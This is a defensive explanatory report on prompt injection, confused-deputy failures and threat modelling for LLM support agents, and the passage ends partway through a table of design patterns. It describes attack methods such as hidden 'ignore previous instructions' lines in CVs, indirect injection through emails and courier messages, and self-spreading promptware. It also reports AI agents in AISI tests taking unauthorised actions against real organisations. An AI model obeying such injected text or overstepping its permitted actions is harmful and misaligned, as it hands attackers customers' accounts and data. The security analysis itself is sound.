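# Security as a matter of degree: threat models and residual risk for LLM-based tools

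## What can go wrong in an LLM-based tool, and what security means for it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies now build these models into other software, such as email clients, search tools, customer support desks and programs that screen job applications. An LLM-based tool is software that gives a model input and uses its output in an answer, a decision or an action. If the tool acts through other software, for instance by sending mail or running code, it is an agent. LLM-based tools are hard to secure because the text they read can change what they do, so anyone who can get text to the model can try to steer it.

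Suppose an online shop has a support assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders, issues refunds and changes the email addresses on their accounts. The model can act only by writing a request, such as one for a $30 refund on a certain order, which ordinary code then executes. The payment code rejects any refund above $50, but in the simplest version of the assistant, no code checks address changes before applying them. Whoever controls the new address can then request a password reset and take over the account, including its order history and any saved cards.

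### How text becomes an instruction

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C (2025) for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a recruiter's system that gives a model an instruction to score whether a CV meets the requirements, followed by the CV itself. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV, perhaps in white text on a white page, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The recruiter would never notice the line, but the model receives it with the rest of the CV. If the model then approves the candidate, it has followed part of the CV as though the recruiter had written it.

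This is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, a 2025 paper with a very similar CV example, distinguishes the prompt, which is trusted because the system's developer wrote it, from the data, which is untrusted because it came from outside. The injected line is part of the data, but the model follows it as if it were part of the prompt.

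The crossing is possible because the model receives all its text as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. When an email comes in, the support assistant's software combines the shop's instructions, the email and the results of any order lookup into one input. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the tags that developers use to mark each stretch of text with a role, such as system for the developer's instructions, user for a person's requests and tool for material from outside. The model should give system text priority over user text, and it should treat tool text as information, never as instructions.

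But the tags are only a signal to the model. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) explain in *ASIDE* that a conventional model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, which is the same wherever the token came from. The word "refund" starts out as the same numbers in the shop's instructions and in a stranger's email. The model has to infer from context which sentences to carry out and which only to process, and it learns to do this more or less well in training.

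Injection can be direct or indirect. In a direct injection, the attacker types into the tool. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, mentions a car dealership's chatbot that somebody tricked into selling a car for $1. In an indirect injection, which Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023) describe in *Not what you've signed up for*, the attacker plants text in material that the tool is likely to read later, and needs no access to the tool. The CV is an example. Instructions hidden in an email are also indirect, by the definition Natanzi and Tang (2026) give in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*. So attacks on the support assistant are mostly indirect, even though the attacker may be the customer who wants the refund. The attacker may also be a stranger whose message an honest customer has forwarded.

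Natanzi and Tang distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its safety policies, for example to explain how to make a weapon. The two overlap, but an injection against the support assistant need not ask for anything a safety policy forbids, because refunds and address changes are part of the assistant's job.

The failure can happen without an attacker. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) simulated an email client using Phi-3-medium, a small Microsoft model. They instructed the model to summarise the emails and never to act on requests inside them. One email, from a colleague planning a team event, asked the recipient to reply with the subject "Confirm". The model produced the command to send that reply.

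### The boundary that SQL has

Security engineers know a similar-looking problem from databases, called SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. Suppose the shop's website builds a query by pasting whatever a visitor enters as an order number into an SQL command. A visitor who enters a fragment of SQL instead can rewrite the command, and the database may return everybody's orders. The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's text separately as the value for the gap. The database engine fixes what the command is before it fills the gap, so it treats the text as a value whatever characters it contains. David C puts the peak of SQL injection at around 2010 and writes that it is now rare in websites.

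A model does not separate instructions from data the way a parameterised SQL query does. Its developers can label an email as data and train the model to give the label weight, but the label and the email both go into the same calculation of the next token. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy of the kind SQL injection has. This is a judgement about how current models work, not a proof. Schneier makes the same diagnosis but expects that someone will eventually work out how to separate instructions from data.

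How much separation a model achieves is something researchers can measure. Zverev and colleagues treat a model g as having two inputs, an instruction part and a data part. They take a task s, some data d and a probe x, which is a small extra command, and define the separation score as

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

where D is the difference between the model's outputs when the probe sits in the data and when it sits in the instructions, and E is the average over many examples. A model that simply glued its two inputs together would score zero. In one example the task is to classify the sentiment of a sentence about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" turns up in the answer when the probe was in the data, the model has carried out the data. The practical version of the score takes the probes that work as instructions and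 counts the share that have no such effect as data. None of the models tested in 2024 scored high. Those models are now old, and the scores matter less than the fact that separation comes in degrees.

In *ASIDE*, Zverev and colleagues build a separation between instructions and data into the model by rotating the embedding of every data token by a fixed angle. The word "refund" in an email then enters the model as different numbers from the word "refund" in the instructions. In open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, this raised separation scores by 12 to 44 percentage points over versions that relied on marker tokens and a written explanation. Attack success in single-exchange tests fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark, but only from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. These were small research models with no security training, so the rates are weak evidence about commercial products. Still,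 even with the origin of every token marked from the first layer onward, the models followed more than a quarter of the injections in the harder test. Marking text as data makes a model less likely to obey instructions in it, but does not make this impossible, as a parameterised query does for a database.

Ye and colleagues give another reason for caution about good results on known attacks. A model that ignores an injected command may have recognized that the text came from an outside source, or it may have matched the command to an attack seen in training. Only the first would still work if the attack were worded in a new way.

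Schneier illustrates a deeper difficulty with the American telephone network of the 1960s. The network carried its control signals on the same line as the voices, so callers could get free calls by whistling at 2,600 Hz. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but the trick stopped working only when a new system, in the 1980s, moved the commands to a separate channel. That separation is harder with an LLM because, Schneier argues, the data is supposed to affect what the program does. For example, "My mug arrived broken, please refund it" is both data and a request that the shop wants the support assistant to act on. A rule against ever acting on an email would make the assistant useless. The shop needs it to act only on requests the sender is entitled to make, but the wording doesn't show whether they are, since a thief can write "This is my account" just as the owner can.

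### The confused deputy

This view of the problem is much older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive debugging output. The company had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics. That directory also held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the place for his debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it, using a permission that he lacked.

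Hardy explains that the compiler held authority from two sources, the company and the customer, and could not keep them apart. His remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for his output file, but he could not make it write to the billing file because he had no capability for that file.

The support assistant is in the same position as the compiler. It has the shop's authority to change any account, and whoever writes in tells it which account to change. David C argues that engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, but that an LLM is "inherently confusable". He therefore advises limiting the harm with ordinary code and managing the rest as a risk.

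Meta had a similar failure in 2026, in an AI-assisted tool for people who had lost access to their Instagram accounts. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026), attackers used a VPN to appear to be near the account's owner, then asked the chatbot to link the account to their own email address. The system sent password reset links to addresses that had no connection to the accounts. Meta counted 20,225 accounts between about April 17 and May 31. According to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts*, Meta regards this figure as an upper bound because some of the requests may have come from real owners.

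The kind of failure is less clear. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts* describes it as a prompt injection at its core. Meta maintains that the tool worked as intended and that separate code failed to compare the new address with the one on file. If Meta is right, a plain request was enough and the attackers didn't have to override the model's instructions. The case is therefore weak evidence about prompt injection. On either account, it is a good example of a confused deputy, because the tool reset passwords for attackers who had no right to reset them.

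### The vocabulary of risk

Security work has settled terms for sorting out a case like this. Natanzi and Tang define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit or trigger by accident, a threat as the harmful event it could lead to, and risk as a combination of likelihood, exposure and impact. For the support assistant, with invented figures:

| Term | Meaning | In the support assistant |
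|---|---|---|
| Threat | A harmful event that could happen | A thief has the assistant put his own email address on a customer's account |
| Vulnerability | A weakness that makes the event possible | The model may act on a stranger's request, and no code checks the new address |
| Likelihood | How often the event happens in a given period | Two takeovers a year |
| Impact | The harm from one such event | $400 in stolen store credit, and a customer who leaves |
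| Safeguard | Anything that lowers likelihood or impact; deterministic if ordinary code enforces it and no wording of the model's input can change it | Code that waits for a confirmation from the old address before it makes the change |
| Residual risk | The likelihood and size of loss that remain with the safeguards in place | A thief who has already broken into the customer's mailbox can confirm the change himself |
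| Guarantee | A claim that a stated class of attack cannot succeed, given stated assumptions | No email can produce a single refund above $50, if the payment code is correct and every refund goes through it |

A guarantee covers only what it states. If a hundred dishonest emails each get a $50 refund, the shop loses $5,000 even though the guarantee about single refunds still holds.

### What "secure" can mean

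A shop owner who asks whether the assistant is secure might want to know whether any attack of a stated kind can succeed. For example, can any email from an attacker move an account to a new address without a confirmation from the old one? The programmer Simon Willison represents this view of security. He and Baibhav Bista worked out the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the text. The researchers at Google and ETH whom David C cites for designs that restore a boundary outside the model also represent this view.

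The owner might instead accept that some attacks will succeed, and ask whether they are rare enough, or do little enough harm, for the shop to tolerate. David C argues for this standard, and OpenAI leans toward it in a post, quoted by Fortune (2025), that calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

The last option is to compare the assistant with the clerk who would otherwise answer the emails, and ask whether fraudsters mislead it more often than they mislead her. In a March 2026 post on designing agents to resist prompt injection, OpenAI makes a similar comparison with a customer service worker exposed to people who try to deceive them. A reader commenting on Schneier's essay says outright that technology only has to seem nearly as good as people at the task.

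The answers can differ for the same assistant. A confirmation step in code would stop an email alone from moving an account. Dishonest customers might still collect more $50 refunds than the shop can afford, and the clerk might have paid out just as many.

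## How a threat model for an LLM-based tool is built

A threat model is a written account of what a system has to protect, who might attack it, how they could do so, and what its owner does about each route of attack. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) divides the work into four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong with it, what the team will do about that, and whether it did the job well. Taking the questions in order keeps a team from, for example, buying a filter for malicious prompts before anyone has written down what a malicious prompt could achieve.

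### What are we working on?

Teams often describe the system with a data flow diagram, which follows a request through the system and records what happens at each step. The Amazon Web Services guide *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk* adds assumptions about how people will use the system, the reasons for the main design decisions, and what the business most fears losing.

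The support assistant's diagram begins with an email arriving at the shop's mail server. The assistant's software combines the email with the shop's instructions and sends both to a model that an outside company runs. The model writes a request for the order, and code fetches the record from the shop's database. The record includes a delivery note that the customer typed at checkout and the latest tracking message from the courier. All of this goes back to the model, which writes a reply, a request for a refund or a request to change the email address on an account. The payment code enforces the $50 limit and sends the money to the card that paid for the order, while the account code still checks nothing. If the model can't settle a case, it writes a summary for a clerk, who can change any account and approve larger refunds.

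Next the team marks the trust boundaries, the points where text or a request passes from someone with little authority to a component with more. The mail server is an obvious one, since anybody can write to it. Another runs through the shop's own database, because customers wrote the delivery notes and the courier wrote the tracking messages. Storing their text there doesn't give it the shop's authority. A third boundary lies between the model and the code that carries out its requests. Any outside text in the input may have shaped the output, so the payment and account code should trust a request from the model no more than one from whoever wrote the email. The clerk faces the same problem when she reads a summary, which may repeat a stranger's claims in the shop's own tone.

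### What can go wrong?

With the diagram in hand, the team can list sources and sinks. A source is a place where an attacker can put text before the model, and a sink is an action that does harm if the attacker steers it. Each pair of a source and a sink is a possible threat, although some pairs turn out to be worth nothing to anybody:

| Source | Refund of up to $50 | New email address on an account | Reply from the shop |
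|---|---|---|---|
| Email from the account's owner | She claims a breakage that never happened | No gain, since the account is hers | No gain, since the order details are hers |
| Email from a stranger | Little gain, since the money goes to the owner's card | He takes over the account | He learns what the owner bought and where she lives |
| Delivery note typed at checkout | The buyer argues for a refund in advance | The note names another customer's account, and waits until the model reads it | The reply brings the buyer another customer's details |
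| Courier's tracking message | The shop loses money on many orders at once | One altered message threatens every customer with a parcel in transit | Customers receive a fraudulent link from an address they trust |

The address change is a worse sink than the refund. A wrong refund costs the shop at most $50, shows up in its accounts and doesn't affect other customers. A wrong address change has no such limit, because it gives the thief everything the account holds and sends him the notices that might have warned the owner. If the shop has one week of engineering time, it should spend it on address changes, even if refund fraud turns out to be far more common.

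The email assistant reads text from strangers, can look up private records and can send messages out, a combination that Willison calls the lethal trifecta. Its ability to reply is easy to overlook because answering email seems harmless.

AWS has a template for writing such threats down. It covers who the attacker is, what he needs beforehand, what he can do, what that leads to and which assets are harmed. A threat written this way is specific enough to test. For the worst pair, it might read: "A thief who knows a customer's name can email the assistant and have it put his address on her account, which leads to a password reset and the loss of her store credit, order history and saved cards."

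It also needs a particular thief. Natanzi and Tang advise keeping the place of an attack apart from the abilities of the attacker, and they distinguish a user who merely types prompts from one who submits many and improves them according to the answers. For the shop, four attackers cover most of the ground:

| Attacker | Goal | Access | Skill | Tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunist | A refund he isn't owed | His own account and mailbox | Low; he copies wording from a forum | A handful |
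| Organised fraudster | Accounts to empty or sell | Many mailboxes, and customer lists stolen elsewhere | High; he keeps whatever wording works | Thousands |
| Insider | Money or revenge | The shop's instructions, its database, perhaps its code | Moderate, with good knowledge of the checks | Few |
| Supplier, or someone who has broken into one | Access to many shops at once | Tracking messages, an add-on or the model itself | High | One change that reaches every conversation |

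A filter that stops 999 emails in 1,000 will probably defeat the opportunist, whereas the fraudster can send another thousand.

*Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a slightly different set of attackers for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent: one who controls outside content, one who corrupts the supply chain, and a malicious tenant, meaning an authorised user who tries to reach other users' data. It cites an audit in which about 26% of community-contributed tools for agents had security vulnerabilities, so the supplier should have a row even if most of those flaws were honest mistakes. The paper leaves out persuasion outside the agent's own channels, but the shop has to include it because the thief can also write to its clerk.

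A threat model can't include every possible attacker. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026), a threat modelling method for agents, starts from a standard US government list of attackers that runs from lone outsiders to nation states. It keeps only those with a believable motive and a workable route in, so a mug shop, for example, can leave out nation states.

### What the checklists add

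A team that relies only on its own imagination will miss threats, so most teams also work through a checklist. The oldest in common use is STRIDE, which stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. It covers many of the threats to the support assistant. A thief who writes as the owner is spoofing. If a customer denies having asked for a refund and the log can't show who did, that is repudiation. Someone who sends thousands of very long emails to run up the shop's model bill is attempting a denial of service. But STRIDE doesn't prompt the team to consider a model that invents a returns policy, or a clerk who stops reading the summaries she approves.

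To fill this gap, *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) provides a companion list of eight threats: prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphisation, non-explainable answers, training problems, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases. Anthropomorphisation leads to design errors because people expect an instruction such as "never change an address without checking" to work on a model as it would on a person. A shop that counts that instruction as a safeguard has made the mistake Shostack describes.

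He intends the eight answers as prompts for discussion and warns that a threat the team finds may not fit neatly under any of them. The list applies only to the LLM parts of a system, and STRIDE still covers the whole system. The list deliberately leaves out defences, and it does not help a team decide which answer matters most.

OWASP, a software security foundation, publishes separate lists of risks for LLM applications and for agents. The 2025 list for LLM applications includes prompt injection, improper handling of the model's output, and excessive agency (giving a tool more authority than its job requires). The list for agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, came out in December 2025. An OWASP guide from February 2025 covers an agent's memory, planning and use of tools. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a growing catalogue of the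 tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems.

Shostack finds ATLAS laborious to learn and says that most of its tactics overlap with those in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional attacks. He also complains that OWASP's LLM list separates sensitive information disclosure from system prompt leakage, which STRIDE would treat as one threat. He is comparing them with his own product, so his criticisms deserve somewhat less weight. Van hamme and colleagues object more fundamentally that such resources mainly describe classes of problem. A shop can read in OWASP's list that excessive agency is dangerous, but it has to work out for itself that its address changes are an example and its refunds mostly are not.

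### An attack tree for account takeover

An attack tree, a device that Schneier described in 1999, shows how separate threats combine. The attacker's goal stands at the top, and below it are the ways to reach it. At some points any one branch will do, and at others every step has to succeed. For the support assistant, the goal is control of a customer's account, and any of four branches is enough:

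- The assistant changes the email address. This takes four steps, all of which must succeed:
  - The thief's text reaches the model in an email, a delivery note or a tracking message. Safeguard: software strips hidden text and blocks known attacks, which only lowers the odds.
  - The model requests a change to the victim's account. Safeguard: code lets each conversation touch only the account registered to the sender, after checking that nobody forged the sender's address.
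  - The account code applies the change. Safeguard: it waits for a confirmation from the old address.
  - The thief resets the password. Safeguard: a new address can't receive a reset link for three days, and the old address gets a warning.
- The clerk changes the address after the thief tells her he has lost the old mailbox. Safeguard: she asks for evidence that no email contains, and a colleague has to approve.
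- The thief has already broken into the customer's mailbox and confirms the change himself. Safeguard: the shop also sends a code to her phone.
- An insider or a supplier removes the check from the account code. Safeguard: a second engineer reviews every change to it.

In the first branch, one reliable safeguard is enough, because the thief needs all four steps. Even if his text gets through and the model sometimes obeys it, the shop can still stop him at the third step. At the top of the tree, however, the thief needs only one branch to succeed. Once the confirmation is in place, he can give up on the assistant and write to the clerk, claiming to have lost access to his mailbox. The shop can't just close that branch, because some customers really have lost access to theirs. Meta's recovery tool, which attackers used to take over Instagram accounts in 2026, served people in roughly that position.

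*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt, Feldman and Nassi, Schneier on Security, February 2026) gives similar advice for longer attacks. It describes seven steps: gaining access, escaping the model's safety rules, finding out what the model can reach, making the attack persist, receiving further commands, spreading to other systems and doing the damage. It recommends assuming that the first step will succeed and breaking the chain at a later step. In one demonstration, an email told an assistant to copy the email's instructions into messages it drafted afterwards, which infected the recipients. The tree above has no branch for this kind of persistence, but the shop would need one if it let the assistant write notes on customers' records, because each note would be a sink when the model writes it and a source when the model reads it again.

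Some attacks use fewer than seven steps. The email demonstration omitted two, and a thief who wants an address changed doesn't have to bypass the safety rules.

### Scoring the tree with CVSS

A tree shows which routes exist but doesn't rank them. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) ranks routes with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to score flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. The paper's example is an imagined healthcare assistant that draws on medical records to answer questions from patients and clinicians. One of the attacker's goals is to interfere with medical procedures, and one way to do that is prompt injection.

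They divide each route into preconditions, which give the attacker a foothold, and an execution step, which uses it. For every node they find a published software flaw that resembles it and borrow that flaw's ratings. These go into the CVSS formula for exploitability, which measures how easy an attack is:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

AV stands for attack vector, or how close the attacker has to get. AC is the complexity of the attack, PR is the privileges the attacker must already have, and UI is whether someone else has to act, for example by clicking a link. A simple attack over the internet that needs no privileges and no action by anyone else scores 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, the highest possible value.

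When an attacker needs only one of several branches, the group takes the score of the easiest, and when every step must succeed, it takes the score of the hardest. The healthcare attacker can reach the prompt in five ways: with a stolen login, malware on a user's computer, a malicious user, a stolen key or an intercepted connection. Malware is the easiest, with a score of 3.89. The injection also scores 3.89, so the whole route does too. Nagaraja and Bahsi add the impact only at the top of the tree, where a serious loss of integrity scores 3.60, and round the sum up to 7.5.

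They then apply defences and work out the score again:

| Defences | Getting access to the prompt | Injecting | Whole route | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Tie each session to the user's device | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| Harden all five ways in | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 |
| Clean up and separate prompt text only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Harden all five, and have a person approve major actions | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 |

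This helps show where effort is wasted. Protecting one entry point achieves little while the other four remain open, and once all five are hard to exploit, adding human approval no longer changes the score. Nagaraja and Bahsi would still add it in some cases, as a last check on high-impact clinical actions.

The scores deserve less confidence. Of the 15 routes in the study, 13 score 7.5 before treatment. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute this to their choice of serious goals and of systems that anyone can reach over a network, and they recommend using the scores to compare defences. But these comparisons are also rough. A filter that moves an attack from low to high complexity cuts its exploitability score by 43%, whether the filter stops half of all attacks or nearly all of them. Monitoring doesn't change the score, because it doesn't make any individual attack harder. Impact is held fixed, so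 a $50 cap on refunds wouldn't change the score either.

One rule can lower the score when an attacker gains more ways in. It counts an injection as complex if most of the ways in that lead to it are complex. Suppose a tree has a single easy way in and scores 7.5. Adding two difficult ways makes the majority complex, so the score drops to 5.9, even though the easy way is still open.

Most of the table is irrelevant to the support assistant. The shop invites the public to write to the model, so an attacker needs only an email account to meet the preconditions. Of the defences listed, only those that act on the prompt text or require a person to approve the action would still apply.

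### MATRA and the OpenClaw case

Van hamme and colleagues tested their method on a case much closer to the shop's. They imagined a developer who runs an online booking platform alone and lets OpenClaw read and answer customer support emails. The agent can also run commands on his computer and has full access to the database of customer details and bookings.

MATRA has four stages. The analyst first draws the data flow and lists the assets, then asks the owner how bad it would be if each asset leaked, changed or became unavailable. Next, the analyst builds an attack tree for each serious outcome. The last stage is scoring, which uses only the grades low, moderate and high.

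To score an attack, the analyst first grades the capability fit by comparing the attacker's skill with the skill the attack requires. An unskilled attacker is a high fit for an easy attack and a low fit for a hard one. The analyst then grades the residual likelihood, which is the chance that the attack still works against the present safeguards, and uses a table to combine the two grades into a likelihood for the attack. The easiest attack on each objective sets that objective's likelihood. If the attacker must achieve several objectives, the hardest one sets the overall likelihood. The analyst multiplies the likelihood by the impact to get a risk score between 1 and 9.

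In the main example, a malicious customer wants other customers' personal details. His two objectives are to make the model obey him and to get the data out. He has little skill, but he needs little to hide instructions in a support email, and no safeguard keeps the email from the model. Impact is high, so the risk score is 9. Van hamme and colleagues then run the agent's commands in a sandbox, a sealed environment with no network connection. The score stays at 9 because the agent's mail tool runs outside the sandbox and the developer's chat app automatically loads images from web addresses, which can carry data out. The score falls to 3 only when they limit whom the agent can email and remove suspicious web addresses from its replies, though the chance that the model obeys the email stays high throughout.

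At a support desk, the list of permitted recipients has to include customers so that the agent can answer them. The attacker in this example is a customer, so he could get around the list by asking for the data in a reply to his own email. The shop would do better to limit which records the code will fetch for a given sender, as in the second step of the attack tree. The fall from 9 to 3 is best read as an estimate for a much stricter list than a support desk could use.

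Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the grades are expert judgements and say that results from attack tests could improve them. They warn that the scoring may underestimate the risk when several moderate routes interact. The scoring also omits the number of tries, so an unskilled customer who writes once gets the same capability fit as one who writes a thousand times.

The method gives the shop a sensible first ranking. Without a check, account takeover through an address change has high likelihood and high impact, so its risk is 9. Improper refunds are just as likely, but each has low impact, so their risk is 3. After the shop adds the confirmation from the old address, takeovers become unlikely and their risk also falls to 3. The two threats now have the same score, although improper refunds cause frequent small losses and takeovers cause rare but severe ones. To choose between them,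 the owner needs to know how often each happens and how much money it loses the shop.

### Same model, less authority

In the OpenClaw case, the safeguards that lowered the risk changed what the agent could do after somebody had fooled it, but the model remained just as easy to fool. An assessment therefore has to cover the model together with its data, tools and authority. Natanzi and Tang note that the same text can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

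Suppose the shop uses the same model, with the same instructions, only to draft replies. The model can read the order the customer is asking about and nothing else, and the clerk sends every message and makes every change herself. An email that takes over an account in the first deployment now produces a strange draft, because the refund and the address change are no longer sinks of the model. The draft could still persuade the clerk to do something foolish, so the team has to ask how carefully she reads when she has 200 drafts to approve in a morning.

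The percentage of injections a vendor says its model resists is therefore not enough to determine whether a tool is safe. The same percentage might be adequate for the drafting tool but dangerously low for the one that changes accounts.

### Harm without an attacker

The threat model so far leaves out harm that occurs when everyone involved is honest. In another of the OpenClaw examples, the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a valid database command but doesn't limit it to unpaid bookings, so it cancels the paid ones too. Customers get cancellation notices, and the payment software starts issuing refunds.

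Van hamme and colleagues score the risk of accidental corruption at 6, or 3 if the agent can only read the database. But they calculate these scores with the impact of deliberate corruption, which they rate as high. Their own table rates the impact of accidental corruption as moderate, which would make the risk 4 with write access and 2 without it. Read-only access is a sound safeguard under either rating, but it also stops the agent from cancelling bookings. They mention a less restrictive alternative, in which the database holds each change until a person confirms it.

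Deng and colleagues describe a failure that built up over several steps. A user asked the agent OpenClaw for a basic security check, and it then altered the firewall and restarted services. Each step was defensible given the one before, but eventually nobody could reach the system.

In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, ran seven models through cybersecurity challenges. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the 122 runs took actions on the live internet that were outside the test and aimed at real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, over nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

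The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of their sandbox, and it had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Nobody had told the agents to keep away from real people. In some runs, a setup mistake led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, although agents also overstepped in runs without that mistake. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are not independent. AISI says it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or to what extent the agents believed the exercise was fictional. For these reasons, 10 in 122 is not a reliable estimate of a shop's own failure rate.

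It should still add a line to its threat model. The agents were trying to complete the task they had been given, and nobody had attacked them. An assistant told to resolve every complaint might, with no fraudster involved, settle a $150 claim by issuing three $50 refunds. The payment code would approve each one. A cap on total refunds per order prevents this, and it works equally well against a customer who tries the same trick.

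### Did we do a good job?

The Threat Modeling Manifesto, under *What is threat modeling?*, and the AWS guide both use an alternative wording of Shostack's last question, which is whether the team did a good *enough* job. This wording suits a tool whose central weakness has no complete remedy, but the owner must then decide what is enough.

AWS recommends turning the listed threats into tests, some of which can run automatically whenever the software changes. To test the confirmation step, an engineer can bypass the model and send the worst request she can think of directly to the account code, which should reject it regardless of its origin. Testing the filter on incoming email takes more work because she needs many attacks, including new ones written by someone who has studied the filter. The result is the percentage of attacks that the filter blocks.

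The team also has to decide when to review the threat model. AWS suggests doing so after news of new attacks, or when a new feature changes where data goes or who can do what. Letting the assistant issue gift cards would be such a feature. A more capable model is another reason for a review, though AWS's examples don't include it. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. The shop's supplier may replace the model behind the assistant several times a year, and these replacements won't change the data flow diagram.

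## The case for guarantees

Suppose the shop's email filter blocks 99 of every 100 malicious messages in a test. Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because the attacker's job is to find the 1% that gets through. He argues that if the defences against SQL injection failed once in 100 attempts, attackers would overrun websites almost at once.

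The argument assumes that the attacker can find the failures, that retries cost little, and that one success is enough. All three are plausible for account takeover. A fraudster can open his own account and test emails on it until the assistant obeys one. Each email costs him almost nothing. He can then reuse the successful wording against every name on his stolen customer list, so the filter's average detection rate on other people's wordings no longer predicts the shop's chances of stopping him.

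For refunds the third premise is much weaker, because one success earns the attacker at most $50 and the shop can absorb a few such losses. The first premise also depends on the model. In *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"*, Willison reports a challenge in which some 2,000 people tried by email to make an OpenClaw agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reveal a secret. They made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. Willison accepts that training has made these attacks much harder, but he still advises against any system in which a successful attack could do irreversible damage, since a more skilled attacker might get through. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) cites a large adaptive test in which attacks succeeded against every frontier model tested.

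Willison (2025), in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, wants safeguards that work however an attacker words the text. He rejects, for security, a comparison The Economist made in September 2025, which held that builders should treat a model as Victorian engineers treated iron of doubtful quality, by adding spare strength. The comparison fails because an attacker looks for the weakest point, which the load on a bridge does not do. Two filters that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss only one in 10,000 if their misses were unrelated, but an attacker keeps whichever emails pass both.

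### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's best-known rule, from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), is that one agent should not combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker who gets text to an agent with all three can tell it to fetch the private data and send it to him. If any one of the three is missing, this theft fails even if the model follows the attacker's instructions.

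GitHub's connector for agents once combined all three: it could read issues that anyone can post on a public project, open private code, and publish proposed changes in a way that exposed that code. Willison lists many similar cases and notes that vendors usually fix them by blocking the agent's means of sending data out, which is generally the easiest of the three to remove.

The shop can't stop its assistant from reading strangers' emails, because that is the assistant's job. But the shop can have code fetch only the sender's account records and send the reply only to that account's registered address. The code must also strip images and unfamiliar links from the reply, because they could leak data, as in the OpenClaw case. The assistant still handles private data and sends mail, but it can send each customer's data only to that customer.

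None of this prevents a false refund, because issuing one doesn't involve stealing data. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, which Willison discussed in *Prompt injection* in November 2025, also covers actions. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, has access to sensitive systems or private data, and can change things or communicate with the outside. The support assistant has all three, and an agent that needs all three should have a person supervising it.

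Meta's first diagram of the rule labelled the permitted pairs "safe". Willison objected that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even if it has no access to private data. One of the rule's authors replied that "sensitive" was meant to cover every system that matters, so such an agent could act only somewhere harmless, such as a sandbox. But Meta changed the label to "lower risk", and the author explained that the rule is a minimum bar for preventing the worst effects of prompt injection, not a sufficient level of security. The drafting tool from the previous section satisfies the rule because it can't act, but the clerk may send a draft that a malicious email has corrupted.

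### Six design patterns

Removing a whole capability is a blunt remedy. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, offer finer ones, all built on one principle: after an agent has read untrusted input, its design should make it impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. They think it unlikely that an agent able to do anything at all can give reliable guarantees while it depends on current models. Their six patterns therefore restrict what the agent can do:

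| Pattern | How it works | In the shop | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | It sends a link to the last order, or to the account settings page | Get the wrong item picked |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its actions before it reads any outside text | "Look up the order, then write to the customer" | Change what the letter says |
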